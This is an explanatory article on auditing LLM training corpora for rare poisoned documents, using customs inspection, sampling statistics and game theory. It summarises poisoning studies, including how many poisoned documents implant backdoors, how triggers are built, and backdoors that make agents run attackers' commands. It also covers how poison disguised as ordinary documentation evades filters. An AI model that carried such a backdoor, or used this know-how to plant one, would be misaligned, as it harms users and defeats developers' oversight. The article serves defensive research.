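# Risk-Based Sampling for Finding Rare Poisoned Examples in Huge Training Datasets

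## The two inspection problems: containers and training documents

Risk-based sampling is a way to choose which items to inspect closely when there are too many to inspect them all. The inspector gives each item a risk score, based on the information that comes with it, and picks high-scoring items with higher probability. Customs agencies choose which shipping containers to inspect this way. Officers cannot open every container that reaches a port, nearly all cargo is harmless, and the few smugglers try to work out what draws inspectors' attention.

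Developers of large language models have a similar problem. A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a corpus of documents. The corpus can contain billions of documents, too many for anyone to check by reading them all. Most are copied from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can post documents meant to teach a model some hidden behaviour and hope they end up in the corpus.

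No published work seems to compare these two problems. The parallels here are inferences from two separate literatures, so a finding about containers is at most a hint about documents until someone tests it on documents.

### How a web corpus comes together

Most web text used for training comes from crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they reach. The largest public source is the non-profit foundation Common Crawl, which releases a new archive roughly every month. Its *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains, gathered in about two weeks, including 479 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Common Crawl counted 2.14 billion pages in its August crawl.

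Few developers disclose how they process such archives, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts at each step. The team began with 104 crawls holding 252.6 billion documents and used software to extract the text from the page markup. Simple rules then removed blocklisted sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies cut the pool to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages cut it to 9.7 billion. A small classifier labeled each document with a topic and a quality score, and the team sampled from the resulting 480 bins, adding academic papers, code and a few other sources. The final mix held 3.87 billion documents and 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

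These steps exist to produce good training text. Deduplication happens to defeat the simplest attack, which is posting the same page hundreds of times, but a unique, well-written poisoned document is subject to the same tests as any other page.

Developers can also score every document with a stronger method. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a public dataset, the company Essential AI ran a small language model over 23.6 billion web documents to label each one's subject, page type, difficulty and quality. The job took 512 AI chips about a week, or about 14 milliseconds of chip time per document. By contrast, a person who spent one minute on each document and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 32,000 years to read the final *Olmo 3* mix.

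### Poisoned documents, triggers and backdoors

A poisoned document is a training example that an attacker has placed or altered to change what a model learns. Often the attacker wants a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word, phrase or pattern, called the trigger, appears in the model's input. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

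*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker alters only the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker also interferes with the training procedure. Only data poisoning resembles smuggling, because the attacker must get the material past someone else's checks. The review also distinguishes triggers that are fixed strings from those that are properties of the text, such as its syntax. A fixed string is the same in every poisoned document, while a syntactic trigger may leave nothing that a simple search would find.

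Fendley and colleagues also complain that researchers use "stealthiness" to mean both being hard to detect and making up a small fraction of the data. These are separate obstacles for an auditor, because random sampling misses poisoned examples that are rare, and targeting rules (tests on an item's records that raise or lower its risk score) miss those that look ordinary.

### How rare the poison can be

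Earlier work on poisoning a model's main training run, called pretraining, assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the corpus, for example 0.1%. In a corpus the size of the Olmo mix, that would be almost four million documents, which few attackers could place. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a percentage is the right measure. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the work.

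The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. This gave 24 set-ups, each run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

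The backdoor was crude and was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. According to Anthropic's plain-language account, each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is an improbable sequence of tokens. They compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working attack.

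With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while with 100 the attack failed at all of them. The 250 documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest (13-billion-parameter) model's, yet the effect was much the same. If documents averaged about 1,500 tokens, as in the Olmo mix, the largest model trained on about 170 million documents, of which roughly one in 700,000 was poisoned.

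Smaller experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Success again depended more on the number of poisoned examples encountered in training than on their share of the data. In fine-tuning, the shorter training on selected examples that follows pretraining, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

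The team acknowledges limits to these results. The largest model it trained had 13 billion parameters. Gibberish and language switching are simple behaviours, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found others, such as writing vulnerable code, harder to instil. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

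Later experiments have supported the finding that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but with a higher threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently. The backdoor, a hidden call to an outside tool, never took hold below 750 poisoned examples, even where those 750 made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. This threshold is three or four times the earlier figure of 250, and near it the outcome depended on the random seed.

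Hu, Hu and colleagues ran a harder test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They tried to plant a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer, and they put each model through the full later training on clean data. The attack never worked in five runs with 250 poisoned documents, on models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 poisoned documents, one 4-billion-parameter model misbehaved at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of the test prompts. The most effective version of the attack succeeded on about 93% of prompts, but only when poison reached 0.1% of the corpus.

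This does not necessarily refute the 250 figure, because the two studies used documents of different sizes. The poisoned documents in Hu and colleagues' runs averaged about 200 tokens each (total poisoned tokens divided by the number of documents), against 1,680 in the earlier study. Their 250 documents therefore contained about an eighth as much text as the earlier 250, and their 2,500 contained slightly more. The number of documents also seems to predict success less consistently here. With the same kind of trigger, 50,000 documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model, which had trained on two and a half times as much text. These were single runs, so the gap could reflect dilution or luck.

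*Poisoning the Genome* (2026) reports that backdoors in models trained on DNA sequences became reliable once poison reached about 1% of the training data, across models with training sets of different sizes. This is evidence against a fixed count, but the number and share of poisoned examples rose together within each run, so the design could not cleanly separate their effects.

Auditors would do best to treat a few hundred poisoned documents as the hard case. That many are enough to teach a simple behaviour to models of up to 13 billion parameters, but probably too few to teach a complicated one. Nobody has published a comparable test on models as large as today's leading ones.

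### The stages side by side

Customs inspection runs in stages, each taking more resources than the last and covering fewer items. According to a speaker on HSDF The Podcast, US Customs and Border Protection reviews data on a shipment before it arrives, when it lands, and again afterwards. The agency's automated targeting system scores incoming cargo. Software flags anomalies, and officers and specialists decide whether they are a real concern. An audit of training data could follow a similar order.

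| Stage | Containers | Training documents |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of every item | Software and analysts score the shipping records | Classifiers score the full text, and could score the web address and date |
| Second look at some items | Scanners image a small share of containers | Stronger models or statistical tests examine the flagged documents |
| Close inspection | Officers open fewer still | Experts read or test a tiny number |
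| Later review | Auditors check records after release | Developers search the corpus again, with the trained model to help |

The two problems differ in several ways. Inspectors screen a container by its paperwork, while a classifier can process the entire contents of a document, which should give the data auditor an advantage. But shipping papers name a sender and a receiver whom the authorities can fine, and a web page may come with only a web address.

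Close inspection is also less decisive for text. An officer who finds drugs in a container has settled the question, but an expert who finds an odd claim on a web page may have found poison, a mistake or a joke. Proving which could mean training one model with the page and another without it.

Customs cannot confiscate one container in a hundred because a computer gave it a high score, but a developer can delete one document in a hundred unread and lose little if the deleted text was ordinary. For the developer, close inspection therefore serves more to check and improve the targeting rules than to clear individual documents.

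The harm also differs, because one container of drugs does damage by itself, while even 100 poisoned documents had no measurable effect in the 2025 experiment. A defender may therefore need to find only enough poisoned documents to leave fewer than the attack needs. Hu and colleagues conclude instead that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning that they must catch almost every poisoned document. Either conclusion can be right, depending on how many poisoned documents the attacker can place beyond the number the attack needs.

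### Measuring a search

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a corpus holds 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter flags one million.

| | Poisoned | Harmless | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 98,999,950 | 99,000,000 |
| All | 250 | 99,999,750 | 100,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that are bad, here 250 in 100 million, or 2.5 per million. Recall, which customs reports call the true positive rate, is the share of bad items that the method flags, here 200 of 250, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the method flags, here 1%.

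Yield, or the hit rate, is the share of inspected items that turn out to be bad. If experts read every flagged document, the yield would be 200 in a million, or one in 5,000. Lift is the yield divided by the share of bad items in the whole corpus. Bad items are 80 times more common among the flagged documents than among all documents, so the lift is 80.

This filter is excellent by most standards, but the experts still have to read 5,000 flagged documents for each poisoned document they find. A team that read 10,000 randomly chosen flagged documents would expect to find two poisoned ones. A team that read 10,000 random documents from the whole corpus would expect to find 0.025, so about 39 in 40 such teams would find nothing.

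That second exercise is a random baseline sample, in which items are chosen for inspection by chance, regardless of their score. Customs agencies use such samples to estimate how much their targeting misses, because a yield does not measure the bad items that nobody flagged. In the example, the 50 missed documents would not show up in any sample of practical size.

If the developer deleted every flagged document, those 50 would remain, fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. An attacker who had placed 1,250 documents would still have 250 left.

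### Two opposed expectations

There is a reasonable case for using a training document's origin to decide whether to inspect it, as customs officers use shipping records to choose containers. Poison has to enter a corpus through some channel, whether a website the attacker owns or a page that accepts contributions, and each channel leaves records such as a domain, an address and a date. Anthropic argues that attackers' main limit has been getting material they control included at all, rather than the exact number of documents they could insert. It also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", since the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

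However, the most effective poison in the experiments of Hu and colleagues was ordinary prose, in forms such as changelogs and forum answers, that stated the hidden rule as if it were routine documentation. They expect filters that look for anomalies to find little to detect in such text. A document's origin may not help much either. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, point out that automated commenting can spread text across many sites that the attacker does not own, in enough volume for some of it to get through crawling, extraction and filtering. Losing a comment is also a smaller setback than losing a container of smuggled cargo, because the attacker can post another.

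In the example, the first expectation is that lift stays high because attackers cannot disguise where their documents come from. The second is that lift falls towards 1 as attackers adapt. At a lift of 1, flagged documents are no more likely to be poisoned than randomly chosen ones.

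## The mathematics of sampling for rare items

Suppose a corpus of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and auditors can closely inspect one million. Whether a million is enough depends on how they choose the documents and on their goal. Finding one poisoned document would show that somebody had attacked the corpus. Making the corpus safe to train on would mean removing most of the 250, which requires a quite different calculation.

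### Random inspection

Start with auditors who draw documents at random, never draw the same one twice, and recognise poison whenever they see it. Write N for the number of documents in the corpus, k for the number of poisoned ones and n for the number inspected. Any given poisoned document escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that all k escape is a product of k terms, each almost equal to that:

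(1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − k + 1)) ≈ (1 − n/N)ᵏ ≈ exp(−nk/N)

The last step works because 1 − x is very close to exp(−x) when x is small. The chance of finding at least one poisoned document is therefore about

1 − exp(−nk/N)

The quantity nk/N is the expected number of poisoned documents in the sample. Here it is 0.25, which gives a 22% chance of finding any. A 95% chance requires an expected number of about 3, since the chance of finding none is then exp(−3), or about 0.05. To reach that, the auditors would have to read 12 million documents. At a minute per document, one person working full time would need about eight years for the first million and 100 years for all 12 million.

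Border inspectors who check plants and fruit for pests use the same mathematics. Their standards come from a treaty, the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC). Under the IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), inspectors choose a confidence level, commonly 95%, and a "level of detection", the lowest share of infested items they intend to catch. The level of detection is usually 0.1% to 1%, according to the IPPC's *A Practical Manual of Methodologies for Sampling of Consignments*. At 95% confidence, detecting a 1% infestation takes a sample of about 300 items and detecting a 0.1% infestation takes about 3,000, however large the shipment. Poison in the example is 4,000 times rarer than 0.1%, so the auditors need 4,000 times as many inspections as the 0.1% level requires.

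The number of random readings needed to find poison depends on the share of documents that are poisoned. Souly and colleagues found that roughly the same number of poisoned documents worked at every corpus size they tried. If that holds, the poisoned share falls as corpora grow, and the number of readings needed rises in proportion to corpus size. If 250 of the Olmo mix's 3.87 billion documents were poisoned, finding at least one with 95% probability would take about 46 million random readings.

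The formula holds even if the poison is spread unevenly, as long as the auditors draw documents one at a time. It fails if they draw whole websites. Suppose all 250 poisoned documents are on one site, and the auditors read every page of one site in a thousand. If the sites are of similar size, they still read about a million documents and expect to find 0.25 poisoned ones. But they find either all 250 or none, so the chance of finding any drops from 22% to 0.1%. Once the auditors confirm one poisoned page, a shared site makes the others easier to find, because they have a reason to read the rest of that site.

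### Inspectors who miss things

The IPPC standard warns inspectors not to assume that they will notice every pest in front of them. An infected plant may show no symptoms, and people make mistakes. The standard gives 80% as an example of the chance that inspecting an infested item reveals the pest. If s is that chance, a poisoned document comes to light only when the auditors both draw it and recognise it, so the formula becomes

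1 − exp(−snk/N)

If readers spot 80% of the poisoned examples they read (s = 80%), the million readings have an 18% chance of finding at least one, and 95% confidence requires 15 million readings. If the poison looks like ordinary prose and readers spot only one in ten, the chance falls to 2.5%, and 95% confidence requires 120 million readings.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that misses are independent. An attacker may write all 250 documents using the same method, so that a given team can recognise either all of them or none. If there is an 80% chance that the team can recognise this attacker's documents, the first million readings again succeed about 18% of the time, but further reading can never raise the chance of success above 80%.

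### What targeting adds

Suppose a targeting rule flags a share f of the corpus, and the flagged documents include a share r of the poison. In the terms of the previous section, r is the rule's recall and r/f is its lift, L. Auditors who read n flagged documents, chosen at random, expect to find L times as much poison as they would in n documents from the whole corpus. Their chance of finding at least one is about

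1 − exp(−Lsnk/N)

provided that there are at least n flagged documents to read. From here on s is 1 unless the text gives another value.

Container inspection records, which a later section examines, provide a realistic weak rule that flags 3.6% of items and catches 6.3% of the bad ones, a lift of 1.75. In the example, 36 million flagged documents would hold about 16 of the 250 poisoned ones. If the auditors read a million flagged documents at random, they would have about a 35% chance of finding at least one poisoned document, compared with 22% if they drew from the whole dataset. They would still need to read almost 7 million flagged documents for a 95% chance.

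A strong rule might flag 2% of a billion-document corpus and catch 80% of the poisoned documents, a lift of 40. If the 20 million flagged documents include 200 poisoned ones, reading a million of them at random should turn up about 10. The chance of finding none is about one in 22,000. Reading about 300,000 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, and would take one person about two and a half years.

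Targeting can also lower the chance of finding poison. A rule that flags 2% of documents but only 1% of the poison has a lift of one half, and auditors who sample only from the flagged documents cut their chance from 22% to 12%. Epidemiologists use much the same calculation, because people with symptoms are more likely to take a test. *Confidence in the dynamic spread of epidemics under biased sampling conditions* multiplies the number of infected people by a bias factor, B, before calculating the chance of a positive result. When infection is rare, B has the same effect as lift.

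Reading a random twentieth of the 20 million flagged documents is also a poor use of the score. If documents with higher scores are more likely to be poisoned, the auditors should raise the threshold until it flags only a million. In *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources*, Hassanzadeh, Dervovic and colleagues (2021) prove that the same holds for fraud investigators who can check only a fixed share of transactions. The best fixed threshold flags just as many as they can check. These investigators must also decide about each payment as it arrives, so the most they could achieve is what they would find by waiting, ranking the whole batch and checking the top. On e-commerce data in which 3.5% of transactions were fraudulent, a threshold that changed with the time of day and the remaining budget found a share of the fraud within 0.01 of that limit, and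 a fixed threshold came within 0.05.

A developer with a stored corpus can rank the batch. But in the same experiments, classifiers had more trouble separating fraud from honest payments as the team made fraud rarer, and results fell further below the theoretical best. Even the rarest version of the data was 1.5% fraudulent, which is 60,000 times the prevalence of poison in the example.

### Finding poison and clearing it

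With the strong rule, reading a million flagged documents will almost certainly reveal the attack, but will find only 10 of the 250 poisoned documents. The share of bad items found equals the share of the corpus inspected, multiplied by recall and divided by the share flagged, a formula that follows from the work of Hassanzadeh and colleagues. Here that is 0.1% × 80% ÷ 2%, or 4%. If the developer removes only those 10, 240 poisoned documents remain in the training data. Deleting all 20 million flagged documents without reading them would leave 50.

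How many poisoned documents a filter can safely miss depends on the attack. Let T be the largest number of poisoned documents at which the attack still fails. For the attack that Souly and colleagues tested, T is at least 100 and below 250. If an attacker places k documents and a filter with recall r removes rk of them, (1 − r)k remain, and the attack fails if that number is no more than T. The filter therefore needs a recall of at least 1 − T/k.

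| Poisoned documents placed | Recall needed to leave no more than 100 |
|---:|---:|
| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

This condition doesn't include yield or lift. Suppose a much cruder rule than the strong one flags 20% of the corpus and catches 99% of the poison. Its lift is only about 5, so it is a worse guide for choosing what to read. But deleting everything it flags would leave two or three poisoned documents, while the strong rule would leave 50. For clearing, the goal is high recall, and the drawback is losing the clean text that the rule also flags.

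Experiments by Hu and colleagues show how partial clearing could work against a harder attack. With one version of their poison, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 20% of the time when poison made up 0.1% of the corpus and 0.8% of the time when it made up 0.01%, based on a single training run at each level. A filter that removed 90% of the poison at the higher level would have had about the same effect as the attacker placing a tenth as much.

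A developer should still aim well below any published threshold, because thresholds are not sharp. *SilentCall* repeated one set-up near the threshold four times, changing only the random seed, and the backdoor fired on 23% of triggered requests in one run and 99.7% in another. The study counted a backdoor as installed only if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests, so an attack that "failed" by this standard could still do harm.

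A filter's average recall can also be misleading. If the filter has an independent 80% chance of deleting each poisoned document, between 38 and 62 out of 250 will nearly always survive. But average recall could also be 80% because the filter catches every document from four attackers in five and none from the fifth, in which case all 250 of the fifth attacker's documents remain. A developer who wants to know whether a filter removes poison needs its recall for each kind of attack.

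Finding a few poisoned documents can help the developer remove the rest. Ten confirmed examples may share a trigger phrase, a source website or a turn of phrase, and the developer can search the whole corpus for it. The more the attacker varied the documents, the fewer this search is likely to find.

### Why even a very accurate detector flags mostly clean text

A detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag about 248 of the 250 poisoned documents and 10 million of the billion clean ones. That is about 40,000 clean documents for each poisoned one.

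Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds that a flagged document is poisoned equal the odds before the test, multiplied by recall and divided by the false positive rate. Before the test, the odds are one to 4 million. The detector improves them 99-fold, to about one to 40,000. For half of its flags to be right, it would have to flag only about one clean document in 4 million. A later section reports how close detectors come to such rates in experiments.

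Auditors might pass the flagged documents to a second detector. Essential AI's labelling model, which did not look for poison, needed 14 milliseconds of chip time per document. A detector that ran at that speed could check 10 million documents in less than two days on one chip. If it were as accurate as the first detector and its errors were independent, it would leave 245 poisoned documents among about 100,000 clean ones, or roughly 400 clean documents for each poisoned one. A third such detector would reduce that to about four. The errors probably would not be independent, though, because a page strange enough to set off one detector will often set off the next.

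How much the false alarms matter depends on what a developer does with flagged documents. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, which is about forensic evidence, quotes the maxim attributed to Blackstone that it is better for ten guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to be convicted. It argues that the best threshold depends on the relative numbers of guilty and innocent people among the possible suspects. A developer would rather delete many clean documents than miss a poisoned one. Deleting everything this detector flags would remove only 1% of the corpus and leave two or three poisoned documents, even though a flag is almost worthless as evidence that a particular page is poisoned.

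### Ranked lists and the square-root rule

So far, each document has been either flagged or not. More often, each has its own score, and the auditors must decide how strongly to favour high scores. A well-known result on this choice looks like an argument against risk-based sampling.

*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) considers a government searching for one wrongdoer among N people. The government knows the probability pᵢ that each person i is the wrongdoer. If it has a complete list, it should screen each person once, in descending order of probability. Any other order takes longer on average, because swapping two adjacent people on the list who are out of order always shortens the expected search.

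Press compared this with screening at airports. Officers there pick person i with some probability qᵢ, keep no record of whom they have cleared, and may pick the same traveller again next week. Statisticians call this sampling with replacement. If the wrongdoer is person i, each pick succeeds with probability qᵢ, so the search takes 1/qᵢ picks on average. Averaging over everyone who might be the wrongdoer gives the expected length of the search:

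M = Σ pᵢ/qᵢ

The qᵢ must add up to 1, so officers can pick one person more often only by picking others less. Raising qᵢ by a tiny amount ε shortens the expected search by about ε × pᵢ/qᵢ². If this reduction were larger for one person than for another, officers could shorten the search by shifting some probability from the second person to the first. The best choice therefore makes pᵢ/qᵢ² the same for everyone, so qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. If one person is 100 times as likely as another to be the wrongdoer, officers should screen that person 10 times as often. The expected search then takes (Σ √pᵢ)² picks.

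Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, prove the result with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also shows that no other choice of qᵢ does as well:

(Σ √pᵢ)² = (Σ √(pᵢ/qᵢ) × √qᵢ)² ≤ (Σ pᵢ/qᵢ) × (Σ qᵢ) = M

Auditors may want to know how many readings it takes to reach one target document, chosen at random from the 250 poisoned ones. Under the strong rule from the running example, the target has an 80% chance of being among the 20 million flagged documents and a 20% chance of being among the other 980 million. Each flagged document is therefore 196 times more likely to be the target than each unflagged one. The square-root rule has auditors read each flagged document at 14 times the rate of each unflagged one.

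| How the auditors choose | Average readings if the target is flagged | If it is not flagged | Overall average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uniformly, with replacement | 1,000 million | 1,000 million | 1,000 million |
| In proportion to probability, with replacement | 25 million | 4,900 million | 1,000 million |
| In proportion to its square root, with replacement | 90 million | 1,260 million | 324 million |
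| From a ranked list, each document once | 10 million | 510 million | 110 million |

Sampling in direct proportion to probability, which Press calls strong profiling, is no better than ignoring the scores, because putting qᵢ = pᵢ into the formula gives M = N for any set of probabilities. The officers waste their effort rechecking the same innocent people with high scores. In *Sqrt-biased sampling*, Vieira compares this to a chef who is looking through a cookbook for one recipe but can't remember which pages he has already tried.

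Auditors can sort a stored corpus, work down the list and log each document they have read, so the bottom row of the table applies to them. Hoogstrate and Klaassen make the condition explicit by working through 16 versions of the search, which differ in whether inspectors can put items in order, recognise the target for certain, draw an item twice and keep records. One of their examples is a ship carrying 5,000 containers, one of which, according to a tip, holds something illegal. If customs can unload the ship and line up the containers on the dock, much as auditors can sort a stored corpus, officers should open them in order of probability. If they can only decide about each container as it comes off the ship, they have to choose at random, with probabilities that depend on risk, and the search takes longer.

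The airport case is a closer match if auditors sample each new crawl afresh and keep no log. Hoogstrate and Klaassen show that items which pass the checkpoint often, such as frequent flyers, should then face a lower chance of inspection each time. By the same reasoning, a page that appears in every monthly crawl would need a lower chance of inspection per crawl than an equally suspicious page that appears once.

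Imperfect recognition changes the ranked search, because a document that has passed one reading may still be poisoned. If sᵢ is the chance of recognising document i as poisoned when it is, and the auditors have already read it mᵢ times without result, Hoogstrate and Klaassen's rule is to read next whichever document has the largest value of

pᵢ × (1 − sᵢ)^mᵢ × sᵢ

Each time auditors read a document and find nothing, its priority falls. With the strong rule and an 80% chance of recognizing a poisoned document on each reading, auditors should read every flagged document four times before reading any unflagged one. This assumes that the readings are independent. If the same disguises fool all the readers, four readings will find little more than one would.

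For sampling with replacement, the corresponding rule is to choose items in proportion to √(pᵢ/sᵢ), so items that are harder to recognise are sampled more often. The ranked search checks such items less at first, because a first look is less likely to reveal the target. Press compares the difference to the old joke about searching under the lamppost. Someone who samples at fixed rates must spend extra time on the hard-to-recognise items, which correspond to the dark areas in the joke, or the search will take far too long whenever the target is among them.

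Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objects to minimising the average time to catch somebody, because that aim assumes there will be more chances. A bomber who gets onto a plane will not pass through security again. Meng instead fixes the number of checks and minimises the chance of escape, which means checking the people with the highest probabilities of being the terrorist. In his example of 880 travellers and 220 checks, the terrorist escapes 15% of the time if officers check the top 220, 34% under the square-root rule and 75% if they choose uniformly.

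Training is also like a single flight, because poison takes effect if it is in the corpus when training starts. Meng's criterion therefore suits the developer better than Press's. But this part of the theory assumes that the probabilities are known and correct, as Hoogstrate and Klaassen say of their own models, and that there is exactly one target. When auditors work down a ranked list with a limited budget, they never inspect the documents below the cut-off. If the scores are wrong, perhaps because an attacker has learned what lowers them, the auditors will not find out from their own results.

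### Estimating how much poison there is

Auditors who read only high-scoring documents also cannot tell how much poison the whole corpus holds. Under the IPPC standard, targeted sampling is a valid way to find pests, but inspectors can draw no statistical inference from it. The problem is worst when nobody knows how likely each item was to enter the sample, such as when experts read whatever caught their eye. *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”* shows that even a very large survey sample of this kind can carry as little information as a tiny random one, after accounting for how people entered it.

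The way out is to sample with unequal probabilities but to set and record them. Let cᵢ be the chance that document i enters the sample. The auditors count each poisoned document they find as 1/cᵢ documents and add up:

estimated total = Σ 1/cᵢ, over the poisoned documents found

Every poisoned document in the corpus has chance cᵢ of adding 1/cᵢ to this sum, so it adds 1 on average, and the estimate is right on average. This method, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, works only if every document has some chance of selection. If recognition is imperfect, the auditors also divide by s.

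Suppose the auditors use the strong rule and split their million readings equally, with 500,000 among the flagged documents and 500,000 among the rest. A flagged document has one chance in 40 of selection and an unflagged one has one chance in 1,960. A typical audit would find five poisoned documents, all flagged. Treating the million as an ordinary random sample would give an estimate of 5,000 poisoned documents in the corpus, 20 times too many. Lohr, in *Random Selection and Democracy in Athens and Asimov*, warns that estimates that ignore the weights can be badly biased in this way. Weighting each of the five finds by 40, the inverse of its chance of selection, gives an estimate of 200.

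The typical audit thus misses all 50 unflagged poisoned documents. About one audit in 40 will find one, count it as 1,960 and report a total of more than 2,000. These errors balance out over many audits, but nobody runs many audits of one corpus. The estimate's standard deviation, a measure of its typical error, is about 325, which is larger than the true total of 250. A simple random sample of a million documents is still worse, with a standard deviation of about 500.

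The expected squared error of the weighted estimate depends on the sum Σ pᵢ/cᵢ, where pᵢ is now the chance that document i is poisoned. Press minimised the same sum, so the square-root rule applies again, and the best choice is to make cᵢ proportional to √pᵢ. In the example, that means about 222,000 readings among the flagged documents and 778,000 among the rest, which lowers the standard deviation to about 284. Survey statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation. An auditor of a stored corpus should therefore read from the top of the ranked list to find poison, and use something close to the square-root rule to estimate how much there is.

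### When the auditors find nothing

The likeliest result of a million random readings in the example is no poison at all. To interpret that, ask how large k could be before a clean sample became surprising. With k poisoned documents, the chance of finding none is exp(−snk/N). This falls to 5% when snk/N is about 3, so with 95% confidence the corpus holds no more than about

3N/(sn)

poisoned documents. A clean million puts the upper limit at 3,000 if recognition is perfect and at about 3,750 if it is 80%. An attack with 250 documents fits comfortably under either limit. To rule out 250, the auditors need 12 million clean readings, and to rule out 100 they need 30 million. As the IPPC standard says of pests, no sample can prove that there are none.

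A clean sample is some evidence against an attack. If auditors initially put the chance of a 250-document attack at 10%, with no attack as the only alternative, reading a million random documents and finding none poisoned should lower that chance to 8%. Finding one poisoned document in the million would suggest a total of 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25 to about 5,600, which includes attacks too small to work and attacks many times larger than necessary.

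Clean results from a targeted sample need more careful interpretation, because any limit they place on the whole corpus depends on the rule's recall. If auditors read a million of the 20 million flagged documents and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that no more than 60 of the flagged documents are poisoned. If they trust the rule's 80% recall, they can conclude that the whole corpus has no more than 75 poisoned documents. But if the recall against this particular attacker is 8%, the limit is 750, and the auditors couldn't tell the difference from the flagged documents.

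The same problem arises after filtering. The strong rule leaves behind 980 million documents. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 100 of them are poisoned, auditors would have to read about 29 million at random and find no poison. Planting a few thousand test documents and counting how many the filter removes would take far less work, but it measures recall only for the kinds of poison that the auditors have thought of.

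## Game theory: opponents who learn the inspection rules

The calculations so far treated each item's risk as fixed. But smugglers who learn that officers rarely open a certain kind of container can switch to that kind. An item's risk then depends partly on the inspector's plan, and game theory offers a way to work out both sides' choices together.

### Two ports and one inspector

Suppose a smuggler can send a load through port A or port B, each of which handles 1,000 containers a week. The inspector can open 200 containers a week across both ports, chooses them at random within each port and always recognises contraband. The smuggler gains $100,000 if the load gets through and loses $400,000 if the inspector finds it, counting the cargo, the fine and the risk of prison. Port B is farther from the buyers, so using it costs an extra $20,000 whether or not the load is found.

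If the inspector opens a share a of the containers at A and a share b at B, the smuggler's average profit is

through A: 100(1 − a) − 400a = 100 − 500a

through B: 80 − 500b

| Opened at A | Opened at B | Average profit through A | Average profit through B | Smuggler's choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 80 | B |
| 150 | 50 | 25 | 55 | B |
| 120 | 80 | 40 | 40 | Either |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 30 | A |

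The inspector does best with 120 inspections at A and 80 at B, which holds the smuggler to an average profit of 40. Any other split makes one port more profitable than that, and the smuggler will use it. The top row shows the result when all past seizures were at A and the inspector sends every officer there.

An inspector can safely ignore a port only if smugglers would avoid it anyway. An inspector with 40 or fewer inspections a week should put them all at A, because smugglers still expect to gain at least as much there as at an uninspected B.

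The best rates, 12% and 8%, differ by 4 percentage points, which is the extra cost of using B (20) divided by the difference between success and failure for the smuggler (500). If B cost nothing extra, the rates would have to be equal. So when smugglers know the rules, an inspector can target one group of containers more heavily only to the extent that switching to another group is expensive.

Officers also have to keep the week's choice of containers secret. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), a study of which network links to monitor, shows that randomising helps only because the attacker knows the odds but not the current draw. A smuggler who knew which containers officers would open this week would use the others.

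In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a plan and the other responds. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a probability of protecting each target, and the attacker observes those probabilities and picks a target. According to *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026), the US Federal Air Marshals Service, the Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such models to schedule patrols or allocate staff.

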